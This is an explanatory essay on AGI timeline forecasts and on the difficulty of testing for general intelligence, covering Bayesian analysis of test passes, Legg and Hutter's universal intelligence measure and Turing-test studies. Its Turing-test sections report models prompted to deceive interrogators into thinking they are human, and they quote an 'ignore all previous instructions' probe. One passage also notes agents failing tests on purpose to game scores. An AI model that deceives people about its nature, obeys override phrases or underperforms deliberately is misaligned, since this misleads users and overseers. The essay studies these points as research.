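The group published its replacement, the AI Futures Model, around the end of 2025. The model tracks "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, and estimates how much of it AI needs to reach a series of milestones:

- An automated coder is good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
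- A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that the company would rather lay off all its human researchers than work without AI.
- "Top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work, which makes it the milestone closest to AGI.

As AI gets better at research, effective compute grows faster and the next milestone comes sooner. The date of the first milestone depended mainly on how fast METR's time horizon was doubling, how much the doublings would speed up, and how long a horizon an automated coder needs.

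The forecasts have moved a good deal within a year:

| Revision | New evidence or assumptions | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Horizon doubles every 4 months, not every 5.5; an automated coder needs a horizon of 1 year, not 3 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | How much AI speeds up programmers; AI companies' revenue | Slightly earlier |
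| November 2026 | METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing | All the forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |

The April revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), attributes the assumptions in the table to Kokotajlo. He lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The change was a judgement about what a company needs from a programmer, which no benchmark measures.

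In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and that disagreements about superexponential growth lead to vastly different forecasts. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they estimate how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, one doubling brings them to 2 times, another to 3 and another to 5. Uplift is closer to what the model needs, but companies seldom publish the data, and it is hard to say how fast a programmer would have been without AI.

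In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

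The evidence for this revision is much weaker than the size of the change suggests. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. If the true figure is near 1.3, AI's contribution is small and the old forecasts need little change. Naam published his criticism eleven days after the revision and concluded from OpenAI's and Google's data that AI was far less useful in real research than such models assume. The revision and Naam's criticism could both be right if Anthropic is well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam says Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report, so outsiders cannot yet check this.

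### Deliberate delays

The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. On November 30 he announced that Anthropic, which he runs, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

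Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, in the AI Futures Project's model, those six weeks delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, and better algorithms can make up for much of the lost time.

Waiting periods would have a larger effect, because they interrupt the feedback. Anthropic is also trying out a rule against using a new frontier model for capabilities research until 14 days after the model is ready. If this rule stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, the modelled median delay would be about two weeks for a superhuman AI researcher and four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole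 industry, which would delay the superhuman researcher by about two months and the white-collar AI by three and a half to five months.

These estimates come from the same model as the forecasts. If AI contributes less to research than the model assumes, a waiting period would delay progress by less than estimated. The AI Futures Project wants governments to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years, and we can't tell from trends in benchmark scores whether they will. A forecast of imminent AGI could prove wrong because people believed it and slowed AI development.

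## Why passing a test may not show general intelligence

Nobody can settle a forecast of AGI without a way to recognise AGI, and the obvious way is to set a test that an AGI could pass. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that inferring general intelligence from a pass is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. Even if every system with general intelligence passes the test, a system without it may pass too. He compares the inference to trying to work out who took cookies from a jar just from the fact that they are missing.

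### How much evidence a pass provides

A pass can still be evidence of general intelligence. Suppose testers examine 1,000 systems, of which 100 have general intelligence. Ninety-five of those 100 pass, and so do 270 (30 percent) of the other 900. Only 95 of the 365 systems that pass have general intelligence, so a pass raises the probability from 10 percent to 26 percent, and most passes are still false positives. A failure is more informative, because only five of the 635 systems that fail, or less than 1 percent, have general intelligence.

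The table shows how the result changes with the quality of the test, if 10 percent of the systems have general intelligence.

| Pass rate with general intelligence | Pass rate without it | Probability of general intelligence after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 30% | 26% |
| 100% | 30% | 27% |
| 95% | 5% | 68% |
| 95% | 1% | 91% |
| 95% | 80% | 12% |

The conclusion depends mostly on the second column, the chance that a system without general intelligence passes the test. This number is also the hardest to estimate, because nobody has yet built most of the systems that will take the test. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence, so he would have put the number for chess near zero. Deep Blue later won by searching through possible moves.

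A high test score can be weaker evidence of general intelligence in a machine than in a person. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explains that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using a general ability that could have been used to learn many other things. A chess program's skill may come entirely from its programmers. IQ tests have the same problem, and Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, discuss a program that could do well on them because its makers had built it around a few common types of question.

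Sometimes even the designers of a test cannot tell which ability it requires. Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles that one of Yudkowsky's panellists thought AI would not solve within two years, were supposed to require common sense. In one version of a schema, city councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and in the other because "they" advocated it. Roitblat suggests that a system might get both right because "feared" appears more often near words like "councillors" and "advocated" near words like "demonstrators". At least ten models have scored above 85 percent on Winogrande, a larger test of this kind, but we cannot tell from the score alone how any of them did it.

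Roitblat goes too far in concluding that benchmarks are of no value for finding out whether general intelligence caused a correct answer. Affirming the consequent is a mistake in a proof, but scientists routinely gain evidence for a hypothesis by checking its predictions. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same result would be if the hypothesis were false.

### Why a half-built AGI might fail every test

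Partial progress is even harder to test. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) thought there were sensible tests for a finished AGI, such as earning a university degree, but could find none for a system halfway there. People had proposed three tasks as tests: making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story and learning an arbitrary video game. For each task, some researchers were convinced that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass, while others expected a narrow program to pass too. The only way to find out was for many people to spend a long time trying to write such a program.

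Goertzel and Wigmore's explanation begins with "cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. Suppose an AGI needs ten components. With only eight, it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it could hardly do anything. The number ten is only an illustration, and they expected many routes to AGI, with different sets of components.

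Their stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", is that for any given task, someone could build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task much better than those six. This might be true because a component that has to work with nine others is harder to build than one that works alone. If the hypothesis is right, a simple narrow program would beat a half-built AGI on any intermediate test.

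A commenter who assesses people with brain injuries recognised the difficulty. Planning depends on many mental processes, so a patient who plans badly could have damage to any of them. Simpler tasks would help identify the damaged process, but narrow AI is also most likely to solve those tasks.

Goertzel and Wigmore concluded that AGI developers should not worry too much about a lack of impressive intermediate results, because two thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two thirds of a brain. They were working on an AGI system themselves, and the same argument could be used to defend a project that was never going to succeed. They admitted that they had proved nothing, and said they would celebrate if someone found a good measure of progress.

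The history of large language models counts against the stronger hypothesis. Developers trained larger networks on more data, and the models improved at many tasks together, without anyone completing a list of components. Hawkins (2025) notes in *Improving AGI Evaluation* that such general-purpose systems now routinely do some of the tasks that researchers once chose as marks of human intelligence. If language models are partly finished AGIs, their results show that a partly finished AGI can do very well on intermediate tests.

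Goertzel and Wigmore could reply that language models are not on the way to AGI at all, or that they still lack something essential, such as the ability to keep learning new skills. In the second case, the weaker hypothesis could still hold for the remaining progress, and adding the missing ability might suddenly make the models much more capable.

### Whether more tests would help

In the discussion of the post, Russell Wallace argued that a single test is of little use because a system that passes may be unable to do anything else. He wanted a test made up of many different tasks. With the numbers from the first example, a system that passes three such tests has a 78 percent chance of having general intelligence, if the tests are independent. But a developer can defeat a test of many tasks by combining a specialised program for each task with one that recognises which task has come up.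 Goertzel expected such a "grab-bag" to do at least as well as any AGI that was not already rather advanced.

Richard Loosemore suggested that testers also ask for a system's history. A machine that makes coffee would count only if it had learned to do so after learning simpler skills. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in all the skills from the start and have the machine reveal them gradually.

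Josh Jordan proposed the Hutter Prize as a test. It rewards programs for compressing human-written text into less space. Goertzel thought that people could make small advances by tweaking existing compressors, but that large advances would be extremely hard and there might be nothing feasible in between. Later progress in language models supports Jordan's idea more than Goertzel's reply. Compressing text and predicting it are mathematically almost the same problem, and language models became more capable in general as they steadily improved at prediction. Kaplan's figures showed that this connection between prediction and general capability later weakened.

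Goertzel was more hopeful about giving systems a wide variety of unannounced tasks and watching them learn. He predicted that AGI programs would do very poorly on such a test until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve suddenly in what he called an "AGI Sputnik Moment". He still worried that the winner of any compound test depends on how much weight each task gets. Another commenter suggested having a machine generate the tasks, but this does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which tasks the machine should generate most often.

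### A score for all possible tasks

Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already proposed a way to weight every task a computer could set. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent, which could be a person or a program, sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. The best guess is one if the coins are fair, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

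The agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*),

where the sum covers every computable environment *μ* whose total reward cannot exceed 1. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that agent *π* can expect in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs a 20-bit program.

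Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments in order to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one, but that answer would be wrong on an IQ test.

The formula gives narrow systems low scores. Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, a fairly complex environment, but does badly almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program that only remembers which actions have led to rewards would score higher. Hutter designed AIXI, a theoretical agent, to get the highest possible score.

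Nobody can calculate an agent's score on the universal intelligence measure exactly, because there are infinitely many environments and the agent may interact with each of them forever. The score also depends on each environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it, which is uncomputable. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, including programs that are still running, and there is no general method for telling whether a program will ever stop. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical approximation, but any approximation can cover only a sample of environments.

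Legg and Hutter regard their formula as a definition of intelligence, and compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern. Statisticians can check a sequence for many patterns, but it may have one that they did not look for. If they defined randomness as passing their checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a system could pass every test that researchers chose for AGI and still lack general intelligence.

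### How the choice of computer changes the ranking

The complexity of an environment depends on the "reference machine", the idealised computer that runs the programs. A maze may need a short program on one machine and a longer one on another, just as a task may take fewer lines in one programming language than in another. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. That change is negligible when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but adding ten bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by about a thousand.

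A simple example has two agents and only two environments, a maze and a number game. On machine 1, the maze needs 2 bits and the number game 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On machine 2, these lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in the maze | Reward in the number game | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

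Agent A is nearly twice as intelligent as agent B on machine 1 but about half as intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter knew that the choice of reference machine could change the order of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that the effect can be very large. In one example, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", with the maximum reward forever, or to "hell", with none. If the reference machine gives this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, an agent scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on that action, which it has no sensible way of choosing. With a suitable machine, AIXI can score close to zero, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

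Leike and Hutter therefore call the measure entirely subjective. Their proofs use contrived machines, which they say researchers should regard as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify a natural one. Choosing a machine amounts to choosing how to weight the tasks, which is the problem Goertzel raised about compound tests.

The measure has a second weakness even on an ordinary machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the rest almost completely determine an agent's score.

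### The anytime test

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the formula into a test that people, animals and machines could all take. They calculated that about 16 of the simplest environments would have about 95 percent of the weight, so a genius who was bad at simple things would do poorly. Their "anytime" test adapts to whoever is taking it, and testers can stop it at any moment and still have an estimate. It works as follows:

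1. Testers replace Kolmogorov complexity with a version that takes running time into account and that a computer can calculate.
2. They choose environments in which an agent can always still affect its reward. This excludes the heaven and hell of Leike and Hutter's proof. Rewards can be negative, and an agent that acts at random should average zero.
3. The test begins with a very simple environment and a tiny amount of time, perhaps a microsecond, because testers do not know how clever or fast the agent is.
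4. After each environment the agent gets a new one, with more time. The new one is more complex if the agent did well and simpler if it did badly.

The size of the change in complexity depends on the reward. Otherwise an agent could fail slightly on purpose, return to the easy environments and collect high scores there. The test never repeats an environment, so memorising earlier answers does not help.

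Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a simplified version of the test that did not adapt. Twenty people from a university department and a standard learning algorithm called Q-learning each did seven exercises. They moved among three to nine connected cells, following or avoiding two characters that moved in repeating patterns. One character, Good, left positive rewards and the other, Evil, left negative ones, and participants had to work out which was which. Q-learning averaged 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant.

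Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was probably not general enough. They had tuned the algorithm for this kind of exercise, and both the sample and the environments were small. Still, a test based on a mathematical theory of general intelligence produced much the same kind of false positive as an IQ test. According to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* page, the anYnt project ended in December 2011, after proposing a more realistic distribution of environments.

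### How good tests lose their value

A test that separates systems well when it first appears may soon become saturated, meaning that leading systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes them. The best score on the MATH benchmark rose from 50.3 percent in June 2022 to 94.8 percent by the end of 2024. Once several systems score around 95 percent, the differences between them may come from luck or faulty questions, and a much better system can score only slightly higher.

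Contamination also makes scores misleading, because models trained after a benchmark is published may pass it from memory. Keeping the questions private helps, but similar questions may already be public.

Hawkins recommends a stricter check, "out-of-time" testing, in which developers train a system only on material from before a certain date and then ask it for something people produced later. His example is the paper that introduced Bitcoin, which combined earlier ideas and needed no experiments. If a system trained on nothing later than those ideas came up with an equivalent design, it could not have copied the answer. However, developers would have to train a special model for the test and be certain that its training data included no later text.

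Developers can also raise a score by optimising for the test, without copying any answers. They may create training data that resembles its questions, or try many versions of a system and keep the one that scores best. If 100 versions each have an even chance of answering any question correctly, and their errors are independent, the best will score about 62 percent on a 100-question test by luck alone. Chollet describes a similar problem on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, where winning models are often so specialised that nobody can use them on real versions of the same task.

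Contamination and optimisation both increase the share of systems without general intelligence that pass. If that share rises from 30 to 80 percent in the first example, a pass raises the probability of general intelligence only from 10 to 12 percent, even though the questions and the pass mark have not changed.

### When it is fair to change the standard

After a machine passes a test, people often decide that the test never required intelligence. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes this "AI effect", in which many people stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a system solves it without full intelligence. The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer learned to do something new, critics said "that's not thinking". Another writer, Reed, contrasted this with how people are judged: "If I beat the world's chess champion, I'd be regarded as highly bright."

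Chollet thinks these complaints confuse intelligence with its products. The researchers who wrote a chess program showed intelligence by working out how to do it, but the program is only the result. In his view, a machine's skill at a task can never demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Roitblat likewise sees "moving the goalposts" as a tacit admission that solving a problem does not show how the machine solved it.

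This is a good defence of some changes to the standard, but not all. Critics learn that a test was weak when they find that a system without general intelligence can pass it. Deep Blue was strong evidence that chess was a weak test. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules changed, Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its programmers intervened. In the first example, critics would be right to raise the 30 percent standard and to trust the next pass less.

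It is unfair to dismiss a result just because a machine achieved it or because researchers understand how the machine works. A full explanation of how the brain works would not make people unintelligent. Critics should instead argue that the method works only on the test, and support this by naming related tasks that the machine fails. They should also be willing to apply the same standard to people and to say what result would change their minds.

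In a 2025 paper, Roitblat wrote that current models could repeat published solutions to problems that require insight, but could not solve such problems when nobody knew the answer, and that a general intelligence would need to. Todd noted in his review of recent forecasts that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. AI could not have memorised the answers to these problems, because nobody knew them. A critic can still fairly argue that mathematics is unusual because computers can check proofs, which makes it easier to train AI to find them. But a critic who now says that solving open problems was never relevant to general intelligence is moving the goalposts.

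## Single-task tests: conversation, coffee and a degree

People have long looked for a single task that only a general intelligence could do. Candidates include holding a conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen and earning a degree. The oldest is the imitation game, which Turing proposed in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?" He thought that answering that question from the ordinary meaning of "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll.

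### Turing's imitation game

Turing's game begins with an interrogator sending typed questions to a man and a woman in another room and trying to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. If men fool interrogators in 40 percent of games, for example, a machine would need to do so in about 40 percent.

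Researchers usually run a simpler version, the Turing test, in which a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if interrogators do no better than chance. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a forecast, not the pass mark.

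Turing thought the game was a broad test because an interrogator can ask about anything people can put into words. An interrogator could expose a program that had prepared answers only about chess by asking it for a poem. He also argued that if nobody can tell the machine from the person, nobody has grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

Critics object that an honest machine cannot pass, however intelligent it is. To pass, it must lie if a judge asks whether it has feelings, according to an article in Scientific American. It can also win by dodging questions or pretending not to know things. A defender can reply that keeping up a lie under skilled questioning takes considerable knowledge about people. This reply is more convincing for a test of several hours than for one of five minutes.

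The result also depends on the judges. In the 1960s people attributed human qualities to ELIZA, a chatbot that followed a short list of rules, and researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

Finally, the test favours human style, so a machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly has to hide it. Hernández-Orallo, in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, recalls arguing in 2000 for tests that were "non-Boolean" and "non-anthropomorphic", meaning that they should give more than a pass or a fail and should not be modelled on humans. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a version without humans. One AI model questions a copy of another, learns to imitate it, and then tries to convince a fresh copy that they are the same model. This version no longer favours human style, but it still tests imitation.

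### What won the Loebner Prize

In 1990 Hugh Loebner launched an annual contest in which judges held typed conversations with a program and a person at the same time. The prize went to the program that seemed most human, even if no judge mistook it for a person.

Robby Garner's Albert One won in 1998 and 1999. Garner had put parts of it online from 1995 to collect what people say to a chatbot, and he built a large database of human statements. The program also contained a version of ELIZA. ALICE, which won in 2000, 2001 and 2004, matched what the judge typed against stored patterns. Casual users could often expose it as a program within a few exchanges.

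The chatbot Eugene Goostman, the runner-up in 2005 and 2008, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to forgive its bad grammar and gaps in knowledge. At a separate contest in 2014, 33 percent of the judges thought it was human. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed the Turing test, but he was using Turing's forecast for 2000 as the pass mark.

These programs won by anticipating the judges' questions and lowering the judges' expectations. Minsky called the Loebner Prize a publicity stunt that did nothing for the field. According to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, such contests have declined since the late 2010s.

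### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Language models revived interest in the test. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) used a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is human. With its best prompt, GPT-4 convinced interrogators in 49.7 percent of games, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA and only 66 percent for real people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-4 convinced interrogators 54 percent of the time in a later two-party experiment.

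The three-party version is harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is human. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. A typical round had eight messages and lasted a little over four minutes.

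Every language model received a prompt with the game's instructions, some recent news and the goal of convincing the interrogator it was human. In the "persona" condition, the prompt also told the model to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The table shows how often interrogators chose each system over the real person.

| System | Students | Prolific | Overall |
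|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If interrogators had been guessing, every system would have scored about 50 percent. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to rule this out, and its low score shows that interrogators could recognise a weak program. However, the interrogators could not reliably tell the human from either model with a persona.

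Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 percent of the time. Strictly speaking, this means the two were distinguishable, since reversing every judgment would have given the right answer 73 percent of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some real people would also be judged human more often than others.

They later repeated the experiment with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to talk for the full 15 minutes, three times as long as before. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers tested GPT-5 instead. The extra time did not help interrogators find the human. With the persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games and LLaMa 56 percent, while ELIZA won 17 percent.

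### What the persona effect implies

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate without making the model more knowledgeable or better at reasoning, so the extra 37 percentage points must have come from something else. Similarly, GPT-4o could write computer programs and translate between languages, but without a persona it did no better than ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI.

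The interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in 12 percent, so they were mostly not looking for intelligence. Their most common reasons for a verdict concerned the witness's writing style, and one of the more accurate reasons for choosing a witness was that it did not know something. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness, or more exactly how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human.

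The researchers deny that the models won by tricks alone, because a model must seem more human than a real person in half its games. This is a fair answer to the claim that slang is enough. But nobody coached the human witnesses, who might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be worse at working out how to do so. The researchers did that for them by writing the persona prompt, and it is arguably the part of the task that most requires general intelligence.

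The results also depended on who the interrogators were. Without a persona, LLaMa was statistically indistinguishable from the humans when Prolific participants judged it, but students easily identified it as a machine. The students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life.

By most definitions of AGI, the passes by GPT-4.5 and LLaMa are false positives, because both models could imitate a person in a short chat but were unreliable at many tasks that people do every day.

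### Other versions of the conversation test

A more capable model can also be worse at imitating people when it writes whole discussions. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked people to tell real social media conversations from generated ones. They found this harder when Llama 3 70B had written the fakes than when GPT-4o had, although GPT-4o scored higher on most benchmarks. The length of the conversation had no significant effect.

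AI judges are unreliable too. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes an experiment in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) turns 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiments into a benchmark for AI judges.

The largest recent study tested more than conversation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, and ran 72,191 short tests on six tasks, including describing pictures, associating words and predicting where people look. An earlier version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?* (2022), found that the result depends on the judge.

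AI might not pass every version of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert interrogators, cash rewards, practice with feedback and conversations lasting several hours. Interrogators in their experiments were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, so training them might help.

### Tests of invention and improvisation

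Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that a computing machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci turned her remark into a test of creativity. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it can repeatedly produce things that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it.

This standard was hard to meet when programmers wrote every rule by hand. But nobody can fully trace how a large neural network produces a given sentence, so even a language model that writes bad poetry could pass. An inventive AGI would fail if its designers understood it completely, and a machine that passes now might fail later because researchers had learned to explain it.

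Mathematics can offer better evidence of originality, because mathematicians can judge whether a proof is new and correct without asking whether it surprised the model's designers. In September 2026, according to AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. OpenAI said that an internal model generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when AGI Society wrote about it.

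Bringsjord and John Licato's Piaget-MacGyver Room tests improvisation. It is named after Jean Piaget, who studied how children's thinking develops, and MacGyver, a television hero who escapes danger using whatever is lying around. The room holds a fixed set of objects that the machine knows about in advance. The machine counts as having general intelligence if and only if it can pass every test that anyone could construct from those objects.

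If the rule is taken literally, every human would fail, because someone with enough objects could build a puzzle that nobody can solve. With very few objects in the room, a narrow system could pass, because developers could train it on nearly every useful combination. The nearest recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles in which a system must discover the rules and the goal for itself. But these puzzles are on a screen, and their designers chose them in advance.

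### Coffee and a degree

The coffee test comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The robot would have to find the kitchen, recognise the machine, work out its controls and locate the coffee, the water and a mug. The test requires perception, manual skill and knowledge of how people arrange their homes.

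Wozniak's test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home. By the end of 2025, robots could do parts of this separately. That April, the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In November, it showed another model making espresso for 13 hours, but with a machine the model had practised on.

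A robot that could only make coffee could also pass, without being generally intelligent, if its makers had trained it on thousands of kitchens. Testers would need to make sure that no human was operating it remotely. When 1X began taking orders for a household robot in October 2025, it planned to have human operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. An AGI with no body would fail even if it knew how to make coffee.

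Goertzel's robot student test requires a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as human students and earn a degree. Passing is meant to show that the machine can learn many subjects over several years and satisfy many examiners. Most adults in the world have no degree, so failing the test is weak evidence that a system lacks general intelligence.

A language model could pass the degree test without being generally intelligent, because it may have read the textbooks and past exam papers before the first lecture. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra answered 57.2 percent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam with the help of tools. Many of those questions are harder than anything in an undergraduate exam, so exams are probably no longer the main obstacle. The result would be more informative if the system learned something new in its first year and used it in a project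 two years later, without its developers retraining it.

### From one test to a set of scenarios

Researchers tried to agree on a test well before language models. In October 2009 a group met at the University of Tennessee to draw up a roadmap to AGI. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) report in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* that the group started with no clear starting point and no agreed target. They thought human intelligence was too varied to measure both comprehensively and in fine detail. They took their broad goal from Nils Nilsson, who had proposed that machines should be able to learn most paid jobs.

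Instead of choosing one test, the group selected seven scenarios, each of which combined tasks with an environment and rules for how the machine could interact with it. Three of them show how much they differed:

- In general video-game learning, the machine sees the screen, hears the sound and uses a controller. It must learn many games, including some that its developers did not know about, and testers record how long it takes.
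- In preschool learning, a robot or a simulated child plays with blocks, balls and other people. Testers can adapt the tests that psychologists use with young children.
- In reading comprehension, the machine works through a primary school reading course, starting with picture books. It eventually has to judge whether a text is fair and what its author wanted.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of competence, including perception, planning, emotion and social interaction. They worried that designers who chose an environment first would pick only tasks that suited it. They refused to put the competences in order because some research groups began with perception and movement and others with logic and language, and any order would have favoured one approach.

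This was a sensible way for rival groups to work together, but it did not resolve their original disagreement. Adams and colleagues did not say how many scenarios a machine must master or how much each should count. They arranged the scenarios along a path of human development from birth to adulthood. That path turned out to be a poor guide to machines, because AI systems were proving new theorems before they could reliably do what a child does with blocks and balls.

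According to AGI Society, a survey presented at the AGI-20 conference in 2020 covered several proposed tests, including the imitation game, the Lovelace test, psychometric tests, the Piaget-MacGyver Room, the coffee test, the robot student test and Nilsson's employment test. These differ so much that a machine could pass several and fail the rest, as today's language models probably would. AGI Society wrote in September 2026 that there was still no generally accepted test.

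### Whether AGI needs a body

Some researchers think a machine needs a body to become intelligent, because human intelligence develops through constant sensing and movement. Adams and colleagues took this argument seriously but did not want to wait for a humanlike robot. They proposed that a simple program, or even a human helper, could stand in for abilities such as fine motor control until engineers had built them. Language models have since weakened the argument, at least for abstract work, because they learned to write programs and prove theorems without a body.

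They have not shown that the physical side of intelligence is easy to add. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal must behave just like a living one. An artificial beaver, for example, would have to build a dam. No AI system was close to passing when the proposal appeared in 2023.

Other people would require an AGI to have a body, because a machine that cannot cook a meal or mend a roof lacks much of what humans can do. But people who are paralysed keep their general intelligence and can still tell someone else what to do. Testers could similarly make the coffee test fairer by having a person wearing a camera enter an unfamiliar kitchen and follow the AI's instructions literally. If the person made the coffee, the AI would have shown that it understood the task, and testers could measure its dexterity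 separately.

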